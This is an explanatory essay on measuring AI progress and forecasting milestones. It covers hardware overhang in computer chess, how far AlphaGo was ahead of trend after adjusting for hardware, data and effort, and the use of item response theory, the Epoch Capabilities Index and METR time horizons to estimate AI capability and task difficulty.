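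To estimate when home computers could search a given number of positions, Hippke collected measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors that cost less than $1,000 when new. He concluded that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a home computer of 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. The home programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software could have brought it to home computers roughly ten years earlier. He warns that the speeds he assigned to each year before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few.

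People often cite an earlier estimate of Hippke's instead. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he put Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level on a 486 processor from 1994, and Thompson and colleagues repeat that figure. He had estimated Stockfish's speed on old machines from a general index of processor speed, and later decided it was better to use measurements of Stockfish itself.

Even so, the revised date may be too late. A 1995 Pentium on Hippke's list ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second. In three minutes it would examine about 1.1 million positions, for which his experiment gives a rating of about 3200. Games between versions of one program also tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so Stockfish may lose less strength on slow hardware than the table suggests. But old computers had much less memory, and ratings from games between programs may not match ratings earned against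 people.

History supports the broad result. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games. Deep Fritz ran on a single processor and examined 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. The minimum computing power needed to beat the best human players has kept falling since then. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 can analyse a game at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality, and that Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on older or low-end hardware.

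### Old software on new hardware

The opposite experiment shows how far better hardware alone would have taken an old program. In *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tested Rebel 6, one of the strongest home programs of the mid-1990s, which was rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. On a modern machine, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest, which implies a rating of about 2689. The new hardware therefore added about 274 points, only 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its original machine and Stockfish 13 on modern hardware.

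This probably understates the effect of faster hardware. Rebel had about two seconds a move in the new games, while its old rating came from games at tournament speed, so some of the benefit of the faster machine went into playing faster. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish at similar speeds of play. Home computers became about eight times faster in those years, and giving the older version eight times the computing power closed half of the 379-point gap between them. The older version needed about 32 times the computing power to match the newer one.

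Hippke concluded that hardware's share of the progress in computer chess depends on the length of the period. He estimated that it accounts for about half of the progress over ten years but only 22% over twenty-five, because an old program gains less and less from each further increase in speed. The 88% that Thompson and colleagues found is compatible with this, because it measures how closely ratings followed computing power while programmers were also improving the software, whereas Hippke estimated how much of the progress would have happened without those improvements.

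The value of better software also depends on the level of play, as Christiano suspected. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, Kominek compared an early version of Stockfish with the much newer 17.1. When the new version examined about 8,000 positions a move, the old one needed about 4 million to match it, or 500 times as many. When the new version examined about 33,000, the old one needed about 256 million, or nearly 8,000 times as many. Measuring how much easier software has made chess therefore requires specifying how well the program must play.

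Something similar happens with language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better methods reduced the computing power needed for training by a factor of 22,000 over ten years. The paper finds that for very small models the factor could be only about 20, less than the 32 it attributes to ten years of better hardware.

### The missing software

Chess required far less hardware than it seemed to in 1997. IBM used a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to do what an ordinary home computer could have done with the right program, which nobody had yet. Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that the computing power exists but the methods for using it do not. Stockfish 8 appeared nineteen years after Deep Blue's victory, and programmers had to discover its methods in the meantime.

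The minimum computing power a task needs measures only part of its difficulty. It leaves out the work of finding the software, and the ability to write good software is part of what people mean by AI capability. A forecaster who learned in 2021 that a 1997 home computer could have beaten Kasparov should conclude that chess needs little computing power, but not that AI in 1997 was about to win on such a machine. Programs on home computers took about nine more years to play that well, and they relied on faster machines as well as better methods.

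Developing some of that software may also have required later hardware. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1997. Since version 12, Stockfish has also evaluated positions with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The training data for version 18 included over 100 billion positions. Stockfish 8 has no such network, which makes it a fairer choice for the experiment, but its developers also tested it on modern computers.

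Chess programmers disagree about how much this matters. In a 2025 forum discussion, Christopher Whittington argued that most of the progress in software came from more speed and memory. Folkert van Heusden replied that he had fitted a neural network of the kind Stockfish uses into 320 kilobytes of memory. Zhukov (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, pointed to a 4,096-byte program with a rating of 3151, though that rating comes from modern processors. These examples suggest that good chess software does not need much memory to run, but they don't show that anyone could have developed it on the machines of the 1990s.

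### Whether 1997 was a surprise about progress

If Deep Blue's victory had reflected a sudden gain in capability, the ratings of chess programs might show a jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays home programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best rating never jumped by as much as ten years of usual progress, or about 500 points at Grace's estimate of about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007.

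The list does show a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress, but part of it came from a change in the testing hardware. The association moved to faster computers at about the time that a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace estimates that the new computers added about 120 points to the average program's rating. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also recorded large jumps, so the new program was also a real improvement.

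The Swedish list shows what a forecaster could have expected without Deep Blue, but it cannot show whether Deep Blue itself was a leap, because Deep Blue was not a home program. At the end of 1996, Rebel 6 was 445 points below Kasparov's 2860. Grace reports a 1994 estimate that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. At 40 to 50 points a year, home programs would catch up with Kasparov between late 2005 and early 2008, and they did so in about 2006.

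Deep Blue reached that level about nine years sooner because IBM used much more hardware. By the team's own rule of 200 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 445 points requires about 170 times the computing power of a home computer. Deep Blue had more than that, examining over a thousand times as many positions a second as Stockfish 8 does on a 1999 home processor. Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of hardware for top-level chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, which also suggests that the early date was due to exceptional spending. Deep Blue also beat Kasparov only narrowly, winning the rematch by 3½ to 2½. That score corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, and six games are too few to establish even that.

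A forecaster who followed the ratings therefore had little reason in 1997 to raise their estimate of AI progress. They already knew roughly how strong chess programs were, how fast they were improving and how much extra hardware would help. They had also had plenty of warning. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than any human. People who had not followed the ratings could still learn something about AI from the match, but they could have learned most of it earlier.

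Progress in chess may have been unusually steady. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that people study chess because it has a long and steady record, which is itself a sign of slow progress without major breakthroughs. In other fields, the reader argued, a single paper can make an impossible problem easy. This is a good reason not to expect equally steady progress on other tasks, but it does not affect the conclusion about 1997.

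Nor could the ratings have settled Hofstadter's question, whether a program would need general intelligence to reach the world champion's level.

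## Go and the adjustment for hardware, data and effort

Go had no rating record as good as the one for chess. Early Go programs seldom played in human tournaments, so nobody rated them, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses about their strength. Google's DeepMind laboratory built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March. Nearly everyone was impressed, but people disagreed about how early this was and whether the early date was evidence about AI progress or about DeepMind's budget.

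### How AlphaGo chose a move

Chess programs can judge a position largely by adding up the value of the pieces. This does not work in Go, IEEE Spectrum (2014) explained, because a single stone is worth little and the value of a position depends on which stones will survive. Go also has about 250 legal moves a turn, compared with about 35 in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo dealt with both problems with two kinds of neural network. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict strong human players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and AlphaGo uses this network to pick out the moves worth considering. DeepMind trained a value network to estimate who will win from a given position, using another 30 million positions, each from a different game that an improved policy network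 had played against itself. AlphaGo combines the two in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It follows one line of play after another from the current position, preferring moves that the policy network rates as likely or that have turned out well so far. At the end of each line, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game and adds that average to the record of every move on the line. When time runs out, it plays the move it has explored most often.

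### Forecasts made before 2016

The 2016 paper describes a win over a professional as something "previously thought to be at least a decade away," citing two surveys, from 2000 and 2002, and a Wired article from May 2014. If the surveys did put a win at least a decade away, they were right. The claim that AlphaGo was early therefore rests on the Wired article, in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program called Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine would need maybe ten more years to win without a handicap. He added that he did not like to make predictions. According to the same article, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had said much the same in 2007. His estimate turned out to be about right.

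Other people expected a shorter wait. Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting, collected several of their predictions the day before the match with Lee. He writes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that in 2015 he asked Michael Bowling how long it would be before a program surpassed all humans at Go. Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and projected that they would pass the best humans in four years. About a year before AlphaGo's win became public, game AI experts at a gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

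AlphaGo was eight years early by Coulom's forecast and one year late by Yamashita's. Yamashita was partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that someone repeating the forecast in early 2015 would have predicted a later date, though probably not one ten years away. Nobody had polled experts systematically, so we don't know what the typical expert believed. Still, Yamashita's forecast, the only one based on measurements, was closer than Coulom's famous guess.

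### Two readings of the same result

As soon as the paper appeared in January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He considered it a sign that little time might remain before AI became dangerously capable. He did not think Deep Blue or self-driving cars had been such signs.

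He took the figure of a decade from DeepMind's paper, which described what people had thought, not a measured trend. But his argument also depended on the kind of algorithm used. The search methods that work in chess do badly at Go, whereas people learn Go by intuition, which he attributed to a learning algorithm in the brain that generalises well. A single neural network design had already learned to play many old computer games. If neural networks could now learn Go too, existing algorithms might be starting to generalise as the brain does. He said he had earlier told people privately that he would regard well-above-trend Go play by a neural algorithm as a warning sign.

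This reading concerns the difficulty of tasks as well as AI capability. Yudkowsky wrote that human intelligence now looked less complicated than people had assumed. In the probability model, that is a *shared error* about the difficulty of every task that seems to need human intuition. Like a leap in capability, it would mean that many other milestones are closer than expected.

Brundage accepted that the result was important but wanted to adjust for hardware, data and effort before comparing it with earlier progress. AlphaGo had much more hardware than other Go programs, a large collection of human games to learn from, and a much bigger team. He argued that the field has several frontiers at once, such as one for small teams with modest machines and another for large teams with enormous ones, so comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes different frontiers.

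### The adjustment in numbers

DeepMind ran a tournament between Go programs, including AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, and computed Elo ratings from the results. Crazy Stone, running on 32 processors, had a rating of 1929. The table gives AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone for several amounts of hardware. It lists graphics chips separately because they run the neural networks. The last column converts the lead into years at 200 points a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave that estimate of the pace before AlphaGo in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky.

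| Processors | Graphics chips | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 | 252 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 | 809 | 4.0 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 | 961 | 4.8 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 1,211 | 6.1 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 1,239 | 6.2 |

Brundage drew attention to the first row, where AlphaGo's hardware was closest to that of its rivals. This version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, with a lead of 252 points, which is roughly one amateur rank and means an expected score of about 81%. It may have been no stronger than the newest version of Zen, another leading program, which briefly reached a higher rank in January 2016, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. The largest version of AlphaGo had 40 times as many processors and 280 times as many graphics chips. The extra hardware alone raised the same program's rating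 from about 2200 to over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors.

The rows in between are less favourable to his argument. Adding a second graphics chip produced 557 of the 987 points gained from hardware, and going from 2 chips to 280 added only the other 430. The version with one chip may have been unusually weak because its two networks had to share that chip, with two seconds per move. Two graphics chips were not unusual in 2015, and Facebook's Go program used as many as 64. If the second row is the fair comparison, AlphaGo was about four years ahead of Crazy Stone on ordinary equipment, and adjusting for hardware removes about a third of the lead instead of the four fifths it removes with the first row.

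The other two adjustments are harder to express in points. AlphaGo's policy network learned from about 160,000 games between strong amateurs, and Brundage had not checked what data its rivals used. As for effort, DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. Brundage compared this effort with those behind Deep Blue and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari video game program to Go unchanged. After all three adjustments he was "at least slightly" less surprised. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the old trend, but small teams with small machines had set that trend, and it wasn't obvious that AlphaGo had beaten a trend that allowed for the extra resources.

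### What the money bought

Spending is a good explanation for when AlphaGo succeeded, as it is for Deep Blue. Experts had said that a company like Google could make it happen sooner, and Christiano also attributes the rapid progress to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

But spending more on hardware had not always made Go programs much stronger. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors made little difference to Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, although they still helped chess programs. That changed in 2006, when programmers adopted a form of Monte Carlo tree search that could make good use of extra processors.

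In DeepMind's own experiments, AlphaGo was rated 1457 with both neural networks turned off, well below Crazy Stone, and 2890 with them on. Both versions ran on a machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips. The rival programs could not simply have used the extra hardware, because DeepMind had already run each one on the best single-machine hardware that program could use. AlphaGo's lead depended on having both the networks and the hardware, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

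AlphaGo's dependence on hardware therefore reflects both DeepMind's spending and a new capability. DeepMind had a method that turned money into stronger play at a task where more money had recently made almost no difference. A forecaster who subtracts all the strength that came from hardware also leaves out this discovery. Even after his adjustments, Brundage himself took the result as evidence that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and reward, gets better with more hardware and data.

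The same problem arose with his forecasts for Atari games. He had predicted that the best median score across several dozen games would be between 300% and 500% of a human tester's by the end of 2017. A system called Ape-X scored 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best result he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. Brundage counts the prediction as correct in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), but quotes a warning from Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari AI whom he had consulted, that comparing Ape-X with earlier systems mostly measured the resources available to researchers. Bellemare also saw a case for crediting methods that work on such large systems.

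The forecaster then needs to know how many other tasks the method can be applied to. Monte Carlo tree search, which first succeeded in Go, is an encouraging precedent. Silver and colleagues note that it later improved programs for planning, scheduling and playing unfamiliar games. However, AlphaGo's networks learned from millions of positions for which the program could determine the eventual winner itself, and few tasks outside games offer practice that is so easy to generate and so reliable.

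### How steady progress comes to look sudden

Go programs took decades to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players, so the human range as a whole is wide. Grace estimates that this took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 until 2017. She chose 2017 because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May of that year, and a stronger version followed in October. People have since beaten strong Go programs with odd strategies. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to make the same progress.

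Wins against professionals make the news, but professionals span only a small part of the range of human skill in Go. computer-go.info assumes that one professional grade is worth a third of a handicap stone, which is a free move given to the weaker player at the start of the game. On that assumption, the weakest and strongest professional grades are less than three stones apart, while a complete beginner is nearly forty stones below the top. Christiano estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year on average from 1980 to 2015. At that pace, a program that starts as a beginner would spend more than thirty years below the professionals and then pass all of them in less than three. People had more warning in chess, where programs gaining about 42 rating points a year would need around fifteen years to get from 2200, which AI Impacts treats as the start of professional level,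 to Kasparov's rating.

Results against a champion make the change look even more abrupt. A program that gains 200 Elo points a year goes from 400 points behind the champion to 400 ahead in four years, and its expected score rises from one in eleven to ten in eleven. Someone who looks only at whether the program wins would see decades of losses and then a switch to mostly wins within four years, even though the program improved at a constant rate throughout.

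People who paid attention to handicaps could see the progress much earlier. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against young Taiwanese trainees who gave it an 11-stone handicap, which put it at the level of a middling amateur. By 2012, Christiano says, the best programs were at amateur 4 or 5 dan, about ten ranks higher. Hut's 1997 forecast of a hundred years was based on how far programs still had to go and did not account for how fast they were improving.

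The narrowness of the professional range only partly explains AlphaGo's rapid progress. The version that played Lee in March 2016 was about 600 points stronger than the one that had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier, a gain that would have taken three years at the old rate. Brundage had suggested that such leaps would become larger as hardware improved. He wrote that if the project had started ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms, it might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman play.

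It was also unclear in March 2016 how far beyond human players AlphaGo was. After its second win over Lee, Yudkowsky wrote an analysis that treated its play as possibly superhuman, meaning that games could look even to human players but the machine would still win. When he published this in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), he added a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the analysis.

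### Self-play and other games

Before the match with Lee, Brundage wrote down what would change his mind. He thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, partly because extrapolating the relation between hardware and rating to five minutes a move gave about 3500, close to Lee's rating. A win would make him more confident that deep reinforcement learning improves with scale, and a loss would suggest that some kinds of thinking were less suited to it than he had believed. He would also raise his estimate of how general the methods were if a program reached similar strength by learning only from games against itself, or if programs using the same kinds of network played other games at a superhuman level.

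In 2017, DeepMind's Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program knew only the rules and began by playing random moves. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It used 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network learned faster at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for the version that beat Lee.

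In December 2017 DeepMind published AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same general method as Go. AI Impacts puts AlphaZero's chess rating at just under 3500, about 600 points above the highest rating any human has reached.

These results change two of Brundage's three adjustments. The human games turned out to be unnecessary for AlphaGo's success, and the hardware used during play can't explain a program that wins every game with a twelfth as many chips. But much of the computation had moved into training, which took 29 million games for the larger AlphaGo Zero. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The adjustment for effort also remains, because the work still took a large expert team with a large budget. But once the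 team had a method for Go, applying it to chess took much less knowledge of chess than Deep Blue's engineers had needed.

Christiano and colleagues returned to the size of the break in 2021, when the whole series of programs was available. Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones and put DeepMind about five or six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back can always find a measure that makes events seem predictable. Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo. The final program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years on trend but took 5, which put it 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used in play and a little more because games between related programs exaggerate differences in strength, but his overall best guess was still about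 ten years.

The figure of ten years is uncertain, because the change of measure had roughly doubled his estimate. It matches the decade that Yudkowsky had claimed in January 2016, but it describes a program that did not exist then. The version that beat Fan Hui was about six years ahead of Crazy Stone before any adjustment, so Yudkowsky had overstated what AlphaGo had shown by that date. The method then improved enough to make his figure reasonable. Someone who applied Brundage's adjustments in March 2016 and stopped there would have underestimated later progress. Brundage avoided this by saying in advance which results would make him revise his view.

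It was still uncertain how much these results implied about progress outside games. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, which fits a distinction Brundage had drawn in 2016 between general methods for building narrow systems and general methods for building general ones. AlphaGo was progress towards the first. For 2017, he gave a 70% chance to impressive progress in transfer learning, where a system uses what it learned on one task to do another, and a 60% chance to human-level speech recognition. He judged that both forecasts had failed. All his errors that year came from expecting too much progress, although the wording of some questions meant he could not have erred by expecting too little.

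The late 2018 essay *Thoughts on short timelines* argued that if advanced AI were close, ground-breaking results should be arriving constantly, yet nothing comparable to AlphaGo had appeared in more than two years. This was a fair test of Yudkowsky's reading, but it came too early to be conclusive. In 2016 he had suggested that the next sign might be a sudden jump in machines' ability to write programs. By early 2026 AI agents were writing web browsers and compilers. These agents were built on language models, which start by learning from human text, so their success is weak evidence that AlphaGo's methods were as general as he had feared, but better evidence for his broader claim that neural networks could learn many tasks that had seemed to need human intuition.

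## Estimating capability and difficulty together from many tests

Chess ratings are based on the results of games between players. Most AI systems take tests instead, but we can treat each question as an opponent and each right answer as a win. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, does this. It gives every test taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates both from one table of right and wrong answers.

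In the simplest version, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, apply to 25 AI tests, a system of ability $A$ answers a question of difficulty $D$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-D)}}$$

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is 1 unit higher, 88% at 2 units higher and 95% at 3. This is the Elo formula in different units, with 1 unit equal to about 174 Elo points.

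Many studies add a slope $a$ for each question, replacing $A - D$ with $a(A - D)$. The steeper the slope, the more a small difference in ability changes the chance of success, and a question with a slope of zero cannot distinguish a strong system from a weak one. Jo and Wilson point out that, unlike with averages, two systems with the same number of right answers can receive different ability estimates because they missed questions with different slopes.

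The share of systems that fail a question is a poor measure of its difficulty because, as Sun and colleagues explain, that share also depends on how capable the systems are. A question that nine in ten weak systems miss may be easier than one that half of the strongest systems miss.

### Three systems and three tests

Suppose three systems take three tests, each made up of many equally difficult questions.

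| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Middle system | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| New system | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Giving the three systems abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the three tests difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, reproduces all nine scores. For example, the Middle system's ability is 1 unit below the Hard test's difficulty, which gives a score of 27%.

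Suppose the New system scores 95% on the Hard test instead of 50%. No set of abilities and difficulties now fits all nine scores exactly, so we look for the best fit. We can find it by hand by converting each score $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which should equal $A - D$, and then comparing systems by their row averages and tests by their column averages. The New system's log-odds on the Hard test rise from 0 to 3. This raises its average over the three tests by 1, so its lead over the Middle system grows from 1 to 2. It also raises the Hard test's average over the three systems by 1, so the test now looks 1 unit easier and no harder than the Medium test.

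The compromise leaves some of the surprise unexplained. It predicts scores on the Hard test of 84% for the New system and 21% for the Old system, but the actual scores were 95% and 12%. A misfit like this can suggest that the New system has a skill specific to the Hard test.

The surprise splits evenly here only because the table has as many systems as tests. In a larger complete table, the system's lead grows by the surprise divided by the number of tests, and the test's difficulty falls by the surprise divided by the number of systems. With twelve tests, three systems and a surprise of 3, the lead would grow by 0.25 and the difficulty would fall by 1, so the change in difficulty would be four fifths of the total revision. As in the two-variable model, the estimate of the less well-measured quantity changes more.

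If the New system were the only one that had taken the Hard test, its 95% score would not change its ability estimate, because the method would give the test whatever difficulty made 95% the expected score. The low scores of the Old and Middle systems prevent this because they are evidence that the test was hard. Under this method, a first success on a task that no other system has attempted is therefore not evidence about ability.

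### Why someone has to fix the scale

If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, each difference $A - D$ stays the same, and so does every predicted score. We can also double all the abilities and difficulties and halve the slopes without changing the predicted scores. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit.

Because of this, the table can't show whether a milestone means that AI in general is more capable than people supposed or that the tests in general are easier. If a forecaster overrated the difficulty of every test by the same amount, the extreme case of a shared error, the scores and the fit would be the same. The table does show how far new systems are ahead of old ones, but a forecaster needs other information to find out what an ability of 2 lets a system do outside the tests.

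### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the method to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests. Most models had taken only a few of the tests, so the researchers dropped those with three or fewer. They used each model's overall score on a test instead of its answers to individual questions, and fitted

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on test } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(A_m - D_b)}}$$

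A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Such a scale helps because most tests are useful for only a year or two. Models soon score nearly 100%, and researchers replace the test with a harder one, on which the same models may score nearly zero. Ho and colleagues found that new tests have become harder as new models have become more capable. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues did not use release dates to fit the scale, so they did not assume this trend. They estimate that better methods would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in training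 computation, though their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5.

Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for the hardest tests are probably too high. A score near zero hardly limits how difficult a test could be. Suppose a system gets none of a hundred questions right. If the questions are 5 units above its ability, this happens about half the time, and if they are 7 units above, about nine times in ten. The result therefore fits 7 better than 5, and 9 better still. Only the penalty for extreme values stops the estimate from growing without limit.

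Overestimating a test's difficulty can make ordinary progress look like a leap. If the questions are actually 5 units above the system's ability and ability grows by 1 unit a year, a successor will answer half of them in five years. A forecaster who relied on an estimate of 7 units would expect this to take seven years and would conclude that AI was two years ahead of schedule. Refitting with the new scores will lower the test's estimated difficulty and remove much of the apparent leap. This is a reason to refit the difficulties before drawing conclusions from a sudden success on a test where every earlier score was close to zero.

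Gaps in difficulty between questions can have a similar effect. Suppose half of a test's questions have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 6. A system whose ability rises from 2 to 4 raises its score from 45% to 55%, and the next 2 units raise it from 55% to 75%. The second gain looks twice as large, although ability grew by the same amount each time. Sun and colleagues found wide gaps in many of the 25 tests they studied. They also proved that if an improvement is confined to a gap, repeating the test may never reveal it.

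### A point above the trend

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a public version of this scale, which combined nearly 40 tests at launch. The website Globaia explains that the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, which can change earlier scores. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026.

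In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous high was 169. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, extended to the release date, gives about 168, so the new model is about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend.

Epoch AI also calculated a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. In early November this range was about 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at its upper edge. Even if the trend has not changed, about one record in twenty should score above the range. But the thirteen record-setting models used to fit the trend line were all within about 2.2 points of it, while Fable 5.2 is 6 points above it. Those thirteen were bound to lie closer to the line than later models because it was fitted to them, but 6 points is still an unusual distance. Part of it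 may come from refitting, since the trend uses September's data and Fable 5.2's score of 174 is from November.

The result is moderate evidence that AI was more capable in November than the trend implied. A single result cannot show whether this was a one-off jump or faster growth. Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects a change of pace by running it on invented data. It usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also found an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the rate had not changed.

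The 2024 speed-up shows that a change can be hard to date and measure even when several sources support it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, 40%, beginning in October. Researchers often attribute the change to reasoning models, but the first of these appeared in September, five months after the index apparently sped up.

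A high score also doesn't mean that a model has improved equally at everything. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, up from 65.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 64.9% on a set of simulated robot tasks, up from 27.6%. These are gains of about 0.4 and 1.6 in log-odds. The model still scored lower than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows (51.4% against 53.9%), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation in earlier models. Anthropic's did better on a programming test than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test that used images. A forecaster interested in robots would therefore learn more from the robot tasks than from the index.

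### Fixing difficulty by the time people need

METR's time horizon gets its scale from outside the AI results. METR recruited software engineers, timed them on its tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, where too few people succeeded or nobody could be timed, it used an expert's estimate instead. It then fitted a curve for each AI system,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

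where $p$ is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The constant $\alpha$ acts as the system's ability, and $\beta \log_2 t$ takes the place of difficulty. Setting $p$ to one half gives the time horizon, $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. For GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes.

Because human completion time fixes a task's difficulty, an AI system's unexpected success on a ten-hour task changes only the estimate of the system's capability. This is justified only if human time is a good guide to how hard tasks are for machines.

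Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve and let each task be easier or harder for AI than its length suggests. Part of that deviation is specific to the task, and part is an error shared by its family of similar tasks. In their model, a surprising success can therefore be evidence about the system, the task or the family.

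Human time was a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects systems from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same curves, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

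They also found that METR's published horizons follow the systems' estimated abilities almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. So METR's chart is a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

They also found that repeated attempts by the same system at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Chance therefore explains less of an AI system's success on a METR task than the formula suggests, and a second run adds little information.

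The method is running out of long enough tasks. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting their ability scale into time horizons. If we apply it to Fable 5.2's index score of 174, we get roughly 120 hours. No one has timed people on tasks of that length for this purpose, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between time and difficulty may change beyond the current range. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

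### Whether the curve changed shape

Since 2024, AI systems have improved fastest on long, hard tasks, which looks like a new kind of progress. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steady rise in one general ability would produce the same pattern. They grouped METR's tasks by how long they take humans and measured how quickly success rates rose, in percentage points a year, before and after the first reasoning models. They then calculated how quickly the rates would have risen in the later period if a single ability had kept rising steadily.

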